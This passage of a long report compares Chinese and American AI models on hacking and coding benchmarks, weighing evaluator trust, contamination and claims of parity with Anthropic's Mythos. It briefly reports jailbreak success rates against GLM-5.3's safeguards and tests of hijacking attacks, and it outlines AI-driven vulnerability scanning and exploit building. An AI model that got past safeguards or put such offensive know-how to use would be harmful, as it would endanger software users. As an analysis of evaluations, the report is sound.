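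The evidence for a gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is stronger. On The Last Ones, K3 succeeded only once, significantly less often than the American model that succeeded in seven of ten attempts. The difference between K3 and another American model, which succeeded in six of ten, narrowly misses statistical significance. K3 also reached a much earlier step on average, so the difference is less likely to be due to luck.

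Luck does not plausibly explain the gap on ExploitBench. If K3 and a model with 20 full exploits were equally capable, K3 would trail 20 to 0 in fewer than one in a million comparisons. This calculation is approximate because the American figure is an average over several models, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

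## Private benchmarks and trust in the evaluators

Most of the evidence so far comes from American and British government institutes, and some of it comes from tests that outsiders cannot see. In May 2026, CAISI and DeepSeek gave very different accounts of how good DeepSeek V4 Pro was, which raised the question of how far to trust such results.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

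Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek and CAISI both used GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score. But DeepSeek's report left out the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst in CAISI's evaluation: CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, which means their makers keep the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. CAISI built PortBench itself. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2 and calls the set that CAISI used "semi-private", because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. These are CAISI's results on all nine tests, as percentages:

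| Test | Subject | Held out | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | No | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | No | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Yes | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46 | Not available | 63 | 79 |
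| FrontierScience | Science | No | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them. The list still affects the result, though. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts for a fifth of the total. If the weights apply to these nine tests alone, the three that DeepSeek left out make up half of V4 Pro's overall score.

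### Did DeepSeek tune its model to public tests?

The tasks in a public benchmark, and often the solutions, are on the internet and can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also train a model on many tasks that resemble a popular benchmark without copying any of them. Both raise the benchmark score more than they raise the model's general ability, so a model that benefited from either should do noticeably worse on a held-out test.

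On the forum Hacker News, the user ollin gave two readings of CAISI's table. Ollin favoured the first, that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro well for public benchmarks but the model was less generally intelligent than GPT-5.5. The second, less charitable reading was that the US government had found American models to be best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

CAISI's own numbers allow a rough check of the tuning explanation, because SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering and only PortBench is private. Here are the scores from CAISI's May and July reports:

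| Model | Country | SWE-Bench Verified, public (%) | PortBench, private (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 90 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74 | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73 | 41 |

V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on the private test, PortBench, than on the public SWE-Bench, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with almost the same public score, dropped by 32 points. The drop is therefore no stronger evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to SWE-Bench than that OpenAI did. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 8 points on SWE-Bench but by only about one on PortBench, although CAISI's margin of error for Opus 4.8 on PortBench is around 4 points, so the test could have missed a real improvement.

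A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply. V4 Pro would then be a weaker software engineer than Opus 4.6, and SWE-Bench would be too easy to show by how much. The scores cannot rule out tuning, since several developers may have done it. A better check would be a new private set of tasks, built in the same way as the public set and at the same difficulty. If a model did much worse on the new set, there would be few explanations other than tuning.

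None of this explains V4 Pro's low hacking score. ollin counted CTF-Archive among the private tests, but CAISI describes it as public. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of its puzzles, less than half of GPT-5.5's score. If DeepSeek had trained the model on those puzzles, 32% would overstate its ability, and the true gap between the two models would be larger.

### How a 2.7% gap and an eight-month lag can both be true

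Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on public leaderboards at 2.7%. That sounds much closer to parity than an eight-month American lead does.

V4 Pro can look close to GPT-5.5 or far behind it, depending on the benchmarks used. On GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests, V4 Pro averages about 95% and GPT-5.5 about 98%, a gap of 3 points. Both models are close to the maximum on these four tests, which leaves little room for a gap. On CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro averages 41% and GPT-5.5 averages 76%, a gap of 35 points.

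A small gap in scores can also take a long time to close. If the best models gain 4 points a year on a test, a model that trails by 2.7 points is about eight months behind.

Percentages are especially hard to interpret on leaderboards that rate models as chess federations rate players. On CAISI's ability scale, V4 Pro is 460 points below GPT-5.5's rating of 1,260, a deficit of 37%. Only differences between ratings matter on that scale, so CAISI could add 10,000 points to every rating, and the same deficit would be 4%.

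### What an outsider can check

A private test protects against contamination, but it also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in the tasks or the grading. CAISI has published a short description of PortBench and its scoring method, but not the tasks, so nobody outside CAISI can reproduce the 44% and 78% scores.

CAISI's private tasks are also more exposed to American developers than to Chinese ones. CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, so their developers never see the tasks. It reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks leave CAISI's computers. There is no evidence that either company has trained on them, but a critic who already distrusts CAISI could reasonably ask how those services handle the tasks.

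ollin's main worry was more ordinary than cheating. An honest evaluator might look harder for bugs when one country's model does badly than when the other's does, and ollin would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

Japan's AI Safety Institute came close to publishing such a mistake. In October 2026 it ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the public test of building exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The model averaged 0.61 out of 16 points, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

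The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it got no credit for whatever it had built. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its turns. The institute then changed three settings at once. Two controlled whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and the third explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose from 0.61 to 8.34, and GLM-5.2's rose from 2.80 to 3.37.

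The institute caught the error because the first result was absurd. If the faulty setup had given GLM-5.3 a score of 4, above its predecessor's score but below Claude Opus 4.8's 5.22, the result would have looked plausible, and the institute might have had no reason to open the logs.

CAISI used the developers' recommended settings, which give some protection against this kind of failure because they include preserving a model's earlier reasoning. For GLM-5.2, it also used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, without which the model scored 5 to 10% lower. But CAISI checked for configuration errors only on question-and-answer tests such as GPQA-Diamond, and a model can do well on those even when a fault in the agent software stops it from using its tools properly.

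ExploitBench is more useful for settling arguments about trust, because anyone can run it. It guards against memorised answers with random checks instead of secret tasks, and three organisations have now used it on GLM-5.3:

| Evaluator | GLM-5.3's score out of 16 | As a percentage | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | About 8.70 | 54 | Three, with credit for any success |
| CAISI | About 9.8 | 61 | Best of three |
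| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.34 | 52 | One |

CAISI, the US agency, gave the Chinese model a higher score than the model's own developer did under a similar scoring rule. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that CAISI routinely marks Chinese models down, and it suggests that the agency knows how to run these models properly and is willing to publish a high score when the results support one. It doesn't fully rule out bias in the private tests, because a biased evaluator would be most careful on tests that others could check.

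The Japanese results also show how often each model achieved arbitrary code execution, the top level, which Z.ai's overall score did not. GLM-5.3 achieved it on seven of the 41 flaws and could redirect the program on an eighth. Opus 4.8 achieved it on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute cautions that it ran V8 on its own, without the other protections of a complete browser. It also could not tell whether the model worked out its attacks during the test or had learned them from published accounts.

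### Who gains from the results

CAISI evaluates Chinese models under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and must also assess American and "adversary" systems and look for foreign influence. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's staff may find it harder to publish results that favor a Chinese model after the head of their department celebrated DeepSeek's poor results.

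CAISI's later reports are more even-handed than that announcement. Its GLM-5.2 report lists the developer's claims beside CAISI's findings. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but disputed the claim that it ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI also found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a much better result than DeepSeek's models got the year before.

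Both low and high scores for Chinese models can also now serve American political interests, so knowing that an evaluator is American does not help a reader predict which way its results might lean. In 2025 low scores supported a claim of American dominance. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party used evidence of strong Chinese models to argue for government action. Their joint report on the spread of Chinese models in American business recommends building an American alternative to the Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen wrote in the foreword that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", citing NIST's finding on GLM-5.3 and a report by an unnamed American developer.

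The unnamed developer's report matches the one Anthropic published on 29 September, in which Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. According to a Donweb blog post, *GLM-5.3*, Anthropic counted 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview.

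Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with GLM-5.3, which is free, so restrictions on open-weight models would probably help its business. OpenAI is in the same position. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills three days after Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3.

Companies that support open-weight models also have money at stake. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so it gains when more organisations run their own models.

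Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its claim, and others have checked parts of it. Japan's institute and CAISI, neither of which sells a competing model, both found that GLM-5.3 was good at building exploits. The evidence on safeguards is thinner. CAISI found that the older GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks it was given, which fits Anthropic's account. The finding that Claude resisted every attack comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

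The Donweb post cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of publicly linked attacks is weak evidence about the test scores, because attackers rarely announce which model they used and may need time to adopt a new one.

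### Evaluators outside the United States

AISI answers to a different government, so it is the obvious check on CAISI's results. Its July estimate of the lag was close to CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. An institute that wanted to flatter American companies would also have had little reason to publicise the December finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5.

UK AISI and CAISI are not fully independent of each other. They tested Kimi K3 together, so that result counts as only one opinion. Both also depend on American companies for access to restricted models and for versions with the safeguards turned off. A sceptic in Beijing would also point out that Britain is a close US ally.

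Chinese evaluators could answer that objection, and some Chinese organisations have tested GLM-5.3's security skills. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS.

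GLM-5.3's search of 269 projects is good evidence that the model can find flaws in real software, but it does not measure the gap with American models. The testers worked alongside the developer, and the reported results include no American model searching the same projects for the same length of time.

The most informative Chinese comparison may be Z.ai's own, in which GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models by more than 20 points on ExploitBench. Z.ai had clear commercial reasons not to publish that result, so it is strong evidence that American models were better at building exploits in August.

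China's security services also take the American models seriously. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an article naming Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that threatened China's critical infrastructure. Chen offered no test results and did not compare the models with Chinese ones. He also used the article to criticise American export controls and closed models, so it has a political purpose too.

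American companies turn off their models' filters for CAISI and AISI, but a Chinese institute running its own comparison would probably have to use the public versions, some of which refuse nearly all hacking tasks. Its results might well put Chinese models ahead even if the evaluators were unbiased and made no errors.

### The models missing from the comparison

Every published comparison covers only the models that evaluators could get and were willing to name. CAISI's May report on V4 Pro compared publicly released models, so it left out the restricted Mythos Preview, which CAISI added in July. Adding it did not change the American lead on CTF-Archive, because GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview there, but it raised the best American score on ExploitBench from 41% to 57%.

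The joint assessment of Kimi K3 has a different weakness. Shen reports that the institutes did not name the American models they averaged, so readers cannot tell how many were publicly available, and other laboratories cannot repeat the comparison. K3's result is easier to check because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run it on ExploitBench.

AISI is open about the limits of its December result. It writes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, so matching Mythos 5 does not show parity with Anthropic's best model.

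China too may have stronger models than its public ones. The House committees' foreword mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Martin also describes leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, possibly to train AI to help with them. The documents do not show that the state has a better model than Moonshot or Z.ai, but the most capable Chinese hacking system might never appear on a public benchmark.

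Delays before release can make the measured lag differ from the real one. Suppose an American company keeps a finished model private for four months, while a Chinese company releases an equally capable model one month after finishing it. If the Chinese release comes five months after the American one, the Chinese company was eight months behind in building the model. If the Chinese company had waited longer than the American one, the real lag would be shorter than five months.

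Release dates are a poor guide to which country's laboratories are ahead, because the lead depends partly on models that neither side has shown to outside testers.

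## Claims that a Chinese model has caught up

Months before AISI's December results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, others claimed that Anthropic's Mythos models had lost their lead. The three most prominent claims of 2026 involved a product from the Chinese security company 360, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and a set of small, cheap models tested by the startup AISLE. All three were about finding vulnerabilities, and none began with a direct comparison with Mythos.

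### 360's vulnerability hunter

By April 2026, 360 Security Technology (Qihoo 360), one of China's largest security companies, claimed that a system of cooperating AI agents had found close to 1,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that more than 50 of them were high-severity flaws, in products including Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. 360 also won the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest, and says the system helped find about half of the vulnerabilities the company identified there.

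The most striking example was a critical flaw in Office, which 360 says its agent found within minutes after everyone else had missed it for about eight years. One quick success does not show how often the agent succeeds, or how long it spent on programs where it found nothing. The company also claimed to have discovered a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but this is doubtful because Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with the discovery.

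Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, analysed 360's Chinese-language announcements for the research group Natto Thoughts. He considered the system significant but thought it did not yet match the reasoning ability that Anthropic describes for Mythos. He compared it most closely to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of vulnerability research but does not do the whole job alone. Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) quotes his view that even if 360 has overstated some claims, AI is becoming "something closer to a scalable engine for vulnerability research".

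In June, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a tool called Tulongfeng at a conference in Beijing and described it as China's version of Mythos. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports Zhou's claim that the tool equals Mythos at finding vulnerabilities and surpasses it in some respects.

360 had probably never run Mythos. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Zhou complained that Chinese companies lacked access to comparable tools. As evidence, 360 said that Tulongfeng had so far found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reuters could not verify the numbers.

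The other 97% may include real flaws, because confirmation takes time. Anthropic had a similar backlog when it announced Mythos Preview. But the number of flaws a company finds also depends on how much software it scans, how carefully others have already checked that software, and how much it spends. Comparing 360's total with Anthropic's therefore doesn't show which company has the stronger model.

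Tulongfeng is also a whole product, while Mythos is a model. CBINEWS describes a group of agents that work out how someone might attack a program and pick its most exposed parts. They then follow data from file to file to find flaws, build a test environment, and write and run an exploit to check that each flaw is real. The system also draws on 360's 20 years of security work and its large collection of malware.

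Zhou put Chinese models 20 to 30% behind in basic capability, so he was not claiming that the underlying models had caught up. He said that China could not wait for them to do so, and he presented the agent system as a way to make up for the gap. *让Agent挖漏洞* (李, 2026) roughly illustrates the idea with a model that would score 80 points alone but might reach 90 with the right software around it. Neither Zhou's percentage nor these scores come from a named test, so they cannot be compared with the evaluators' results.

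360's results may still matter a great deal to defenders. Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to government agencies before disclosing them publicly, and Benincasa warns that the agencies can use the flaws for intrusions. A system that finds many real flaws would be useful to those agencies whether or not its model is as good as Mythos. For comparing Chinese and American models, though, Zhou's own estimate of a gap is more relevant than 360's total.

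### GLM-5.2 and "Mythos at Home"

The comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos at hacking came from a security company's headline. Z.ai did not claim that the two models matched. Its June release focused on coding, where it reported a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8.

That company, Semgrep, sells tools that scan code for flaws. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) appeared six days after Z.ai published the weights. It compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5, among others, but did not test Mythos, despite the title.

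The test covered one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a web application lets one user open another user's data without checking for permission. IDORs are common and hard to detect automatically, because the code is missing a check and contains no dangerous command to search for. The models looked for IDORs in real open-source applications but did not have to exploit them.

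Semgrep scored the answers with two measures. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports. A model can get high precision by reporting only the one flaw it is sure of, or high recall by reporting everything. Semgrep therefore ranked the models by F1, which is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

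| Model | Country | Scaffold | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | Semgrep's own | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | Semgrep's own | 53 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Pydantic AI | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | Claude Code | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | US | Claude Code | 28 |
| MiniMax M3 | China | Pydantic AI | 23 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | China | Pydantic AI | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Probably Codex | 20 |
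| Nemotron Super 3 | US | Pydantic AI | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | Pydantic AI | 17 |

Semgrep's own scaffold lists the places where an application accepts requests and points the model at them. Pydantic AI is a simple general-purpose scaffold, and the models run in it got the code and a prompt with some advice on how to search. The Claude models got the same prompt but ran in Anthropic's coding tool.

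GLM-5.2 beat the Claude models that lacked Semgrep's scaffold, and it cost only about $0.17 per real flaw found. But it led Opus 4.6 by just two points. The scaffold made a much bigger difference. Opus 4.8 scored nearly twice as high with Semgrep's scaffold as without it, and GPT-5.5 scored about three times as high. The other Chinese models were well behind GLM-5.2, so the result does not extend to Chinese models in general. Semgrep warned that the test was "one task, one dataset, one run" and not a fair comparison of raw ability.

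Three days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported a broader claim than the earlier one, which covered one kind of flaw in one run. In evaluations by Semgrep and another company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 reportedly performed on par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. The report still did not mention parity with Mythos. The US government's July tests, which included Mythos Preview, found GLM-5.2 well behind it, especially at building exploits.

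Semgrep finally tested Mythos in August, after Anthropic had made it available inside a product called Claude Security. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gives these results, all without Semgrep's own scaffold:

| Model | Country | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 76.5 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 75.0 | 24.7 | 37.2 |
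| Kimi K3 | China | 76.3 | 24.4 | 36.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 82.6 | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| Claude Mythos | US | 80.0 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 68.0 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 71.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 88.9 | 6.7 | 12.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos in Semgrep's tests, but the two were tested differently. Mythos was run through Claude Security, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models looked only for insecure direct object references (IDORs). Semgrep also used a language model to decide which of Mythos's reports matched a known flaw, but used a fixed rule for the other models' reports. The choice of matching method changed the results enough that Semgrep planned to run the tests again.

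GLM-5.2's lead over Mythos may not be real. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws. If GLM-5.2's recall was calculated from the same total, GLM-5.2 found 23. But Semgrep also reports that GLM-5.2's run cost $4.29, or $0.23 per real flaw, which implies it found about 19. Its recall therefore seems to be based on a smaller total, and Mythos may have found one more flaw than GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2's score also fell from 39% in June to about 27% in August on what Semgrep describes as its standard dataset. That drop is six times as large as the lead over Opus 4.6 that made the June result surprising.

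The August ranking is also a poor guide to general hacking ability. GLM-5.3 ranked below GLM-5.2, although it scored more than twice as high at building exploits. Opus 5 found almost three times as many IDORs as Mythos. The test measures something useful to a company reviewing its web applications, but not the skill that made Mythos famous.

Other Semgrep headlines also sometimes overstate its findings. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* concludes that the new models it tested were catching up with the frontier but "aren't there yet".

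### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE sells a system that uses models from several developers to find and repair software flaws. In April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE's chief scientist argued that small, cheap models could already do much of the new model's work. The evidence came from two of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker take complete control of certain machines over the network. The other was a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

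Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE isolated the relevant code, gave it to eight models with some explanation, and asked each to assess it. The models had no tools and answered in a single response. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, while Kimi K2 worked out part of it.

After a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE tested most of the models on that version as well:

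| Model | Country | Recognised the FreeBSD flaw | Judged the repaired code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | China | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | US | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | France | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
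| Qwen3 32B | China | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

These models recognized that the FreeBSD code was vulnerable, and they explained the actual error and how far the data could overflow the space reserved for it. A model that called all code vulnerable would also have got the question right, but without the explanation. However, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, so a company would have had to check their warnings before relying on them.

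AISLE also found that some Chinese models avoided a false alarm that much more expensive American models raised. It showed more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but is safe, because the program discards the user's input before using it. DeepSeek R1 answered correctly in all four attempts and Kimi K2 in its only attempt, while most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models answered incorrectly. However, this was a single small test, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed it.

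The test covered little of what an attacker does after finding a flaw. AISLE asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw when the attack code was too large for the available space. None came up with the method Mythos had used. Several suggested alternatives that Fort found plausible, but nobody ran them.

### Recognising a flaw and finding it

Recognising a flaw in a chosen excerpt is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Someone has already picked the few dozen lines to examine, and the model can infer from the question that they may contain a flaw. Fort acknowledges that AISLE sometimes added hints and that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

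False alarms also become a much bigger problem in a large search. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files. A model that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would produce about 350 false reports. Someone would have to check all of these to find one real flaw, even if the model never missed one.

A separate experiment by Semgrep shows how much the excerpt helped. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Semgrep gave open-weight and frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the same two flaws. The models ran in Claude Code with various tools and were told to find vulnerabilities, but none of them identified either flaw.

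AISLE replies that a scaffold can do the narrowing. To test this, it built a simple scanner that goes through a codebase one file at a time. Fort explains the three stages in *System Over Model*. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. A second request uses this briefing to look for flaws. Further rounds try to reject false alarms, using text searches of the rest of the code. The model never has to decide where to look, because the scanner covers every file.

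AISLE gave the scanner the complete 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw and ran six models three times each. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 found the flaw every time. GPT-5.4 had missed it in Semgrep's experiment, so the scaffold and prompts probably made the difference. The scanner also reduced false alarms. gpt-oss-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired code as vulnerable in all three direct tests, but it reported no such flaw in three runs with the scanner.

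This is good evidence for AISLE's view that the system matters as much as the model, but weak evidence that Chinese models have caught up. Qwen3 32B, the only Chinese model in the second test, found the FreeBSD flaw in one of three runs, the worst result of the six. It had recognised the flaw every time AISLE showed it the excerpt.

AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of reports passed the scanner's own checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that looked most promising, with help from AI coding assistants, and sent several real errors to FreeBSD's developers, who confirmed some of them. The experiments and scans cost less than $100 in total.

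So a cheap model can find new errors in a large codebase if someone builds a system around it and people check the results, but the scan does not show that it finds as many serious flaws as Mythos would. Fort writes that the simple scanner would probably miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found, and AISLE did not try the scanner on the harder OpenBSD flaw from the first test.

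Fort's later comparison, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three publicly recorded FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. It compares AISLE's full commercial system with Anthropic's, not a Chinese model with an American one. Three vulnerabilities each would also be too few to establish a tie.

### Six questions to ask of a parity claim

These cases suggest six questions for the next claim that one model has matched another:

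| Question | A case where the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Did both attempt the same task? | 360 compared its total of discovered flaws with a model it had probably never used. |
| Did both get the same information? | Qwen3 32B recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt with the excerpt but in only one of three with the whole file. |
| Did the test count false alarms? | Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 recognised the FreeBSD flaw but also reported one in the repaired code. |
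| Is the claim about a model or a system? | GPT-5.5 scored 20% or 61% on Semgrep's June test, depending on the scaffold. |
| Did the test involve finding flaws or exploiting them? | Kimi K3 found more IDORs than Mythos in August but had built no complete exploits on ExploitBench. |
| Who ran the test and chose what to report? | DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro left out the three tests on which it did worst in the US government's evaluation. |

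AISI's December comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 is stronger on these questions than any of the three earlier claims, because AISI sells neither model and gave both the same tasks and tools. But the comparison covers only attacks on networks, so it cannot confirm what 360, Semgrep or AISLE said about finding flaws in source code.

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders could check little of the evidence at first. SecurityWeek noted in April that only a few dozen vulnerabilities were publicly credited to Anthropic, although the company spoke of thousands.

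The claim about exploits is well supported. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181 on the same task, so a change of scaffold is unlikely to explain the increase. Anthropic ran that experiment itself, but other organisations also found a large improvement. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

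Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, they were often right about the scores but were looking at an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

The claim about finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Epoch AI's count of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 major organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

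The same objection applies to 360's total. A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms each one reports.

Reports from companies that used Mythos Preview are favourable but do not settle the matter. Mozilla considered it as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new types of flaw. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Its skill at building exploits helps it avoid false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

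360, Semgrep and AISLE were therefore challenging Mythos where its lead over older models was least certain.

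## Why Chinese models do better on some tasks than on others

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at programming and office work. But it built no full exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, and it usually stalled about halfway through a simulated network attack. By December its successor, K3.1 Pro, attacked networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5.

The summer's results may reflect that Moonshot had not yet trained K3 enough on long tasks. The evidence is limited, but it fits this simpler explanation better than a popular one, that Chinese companies copied American models and missed the hacking skill because American safeguards hide it.

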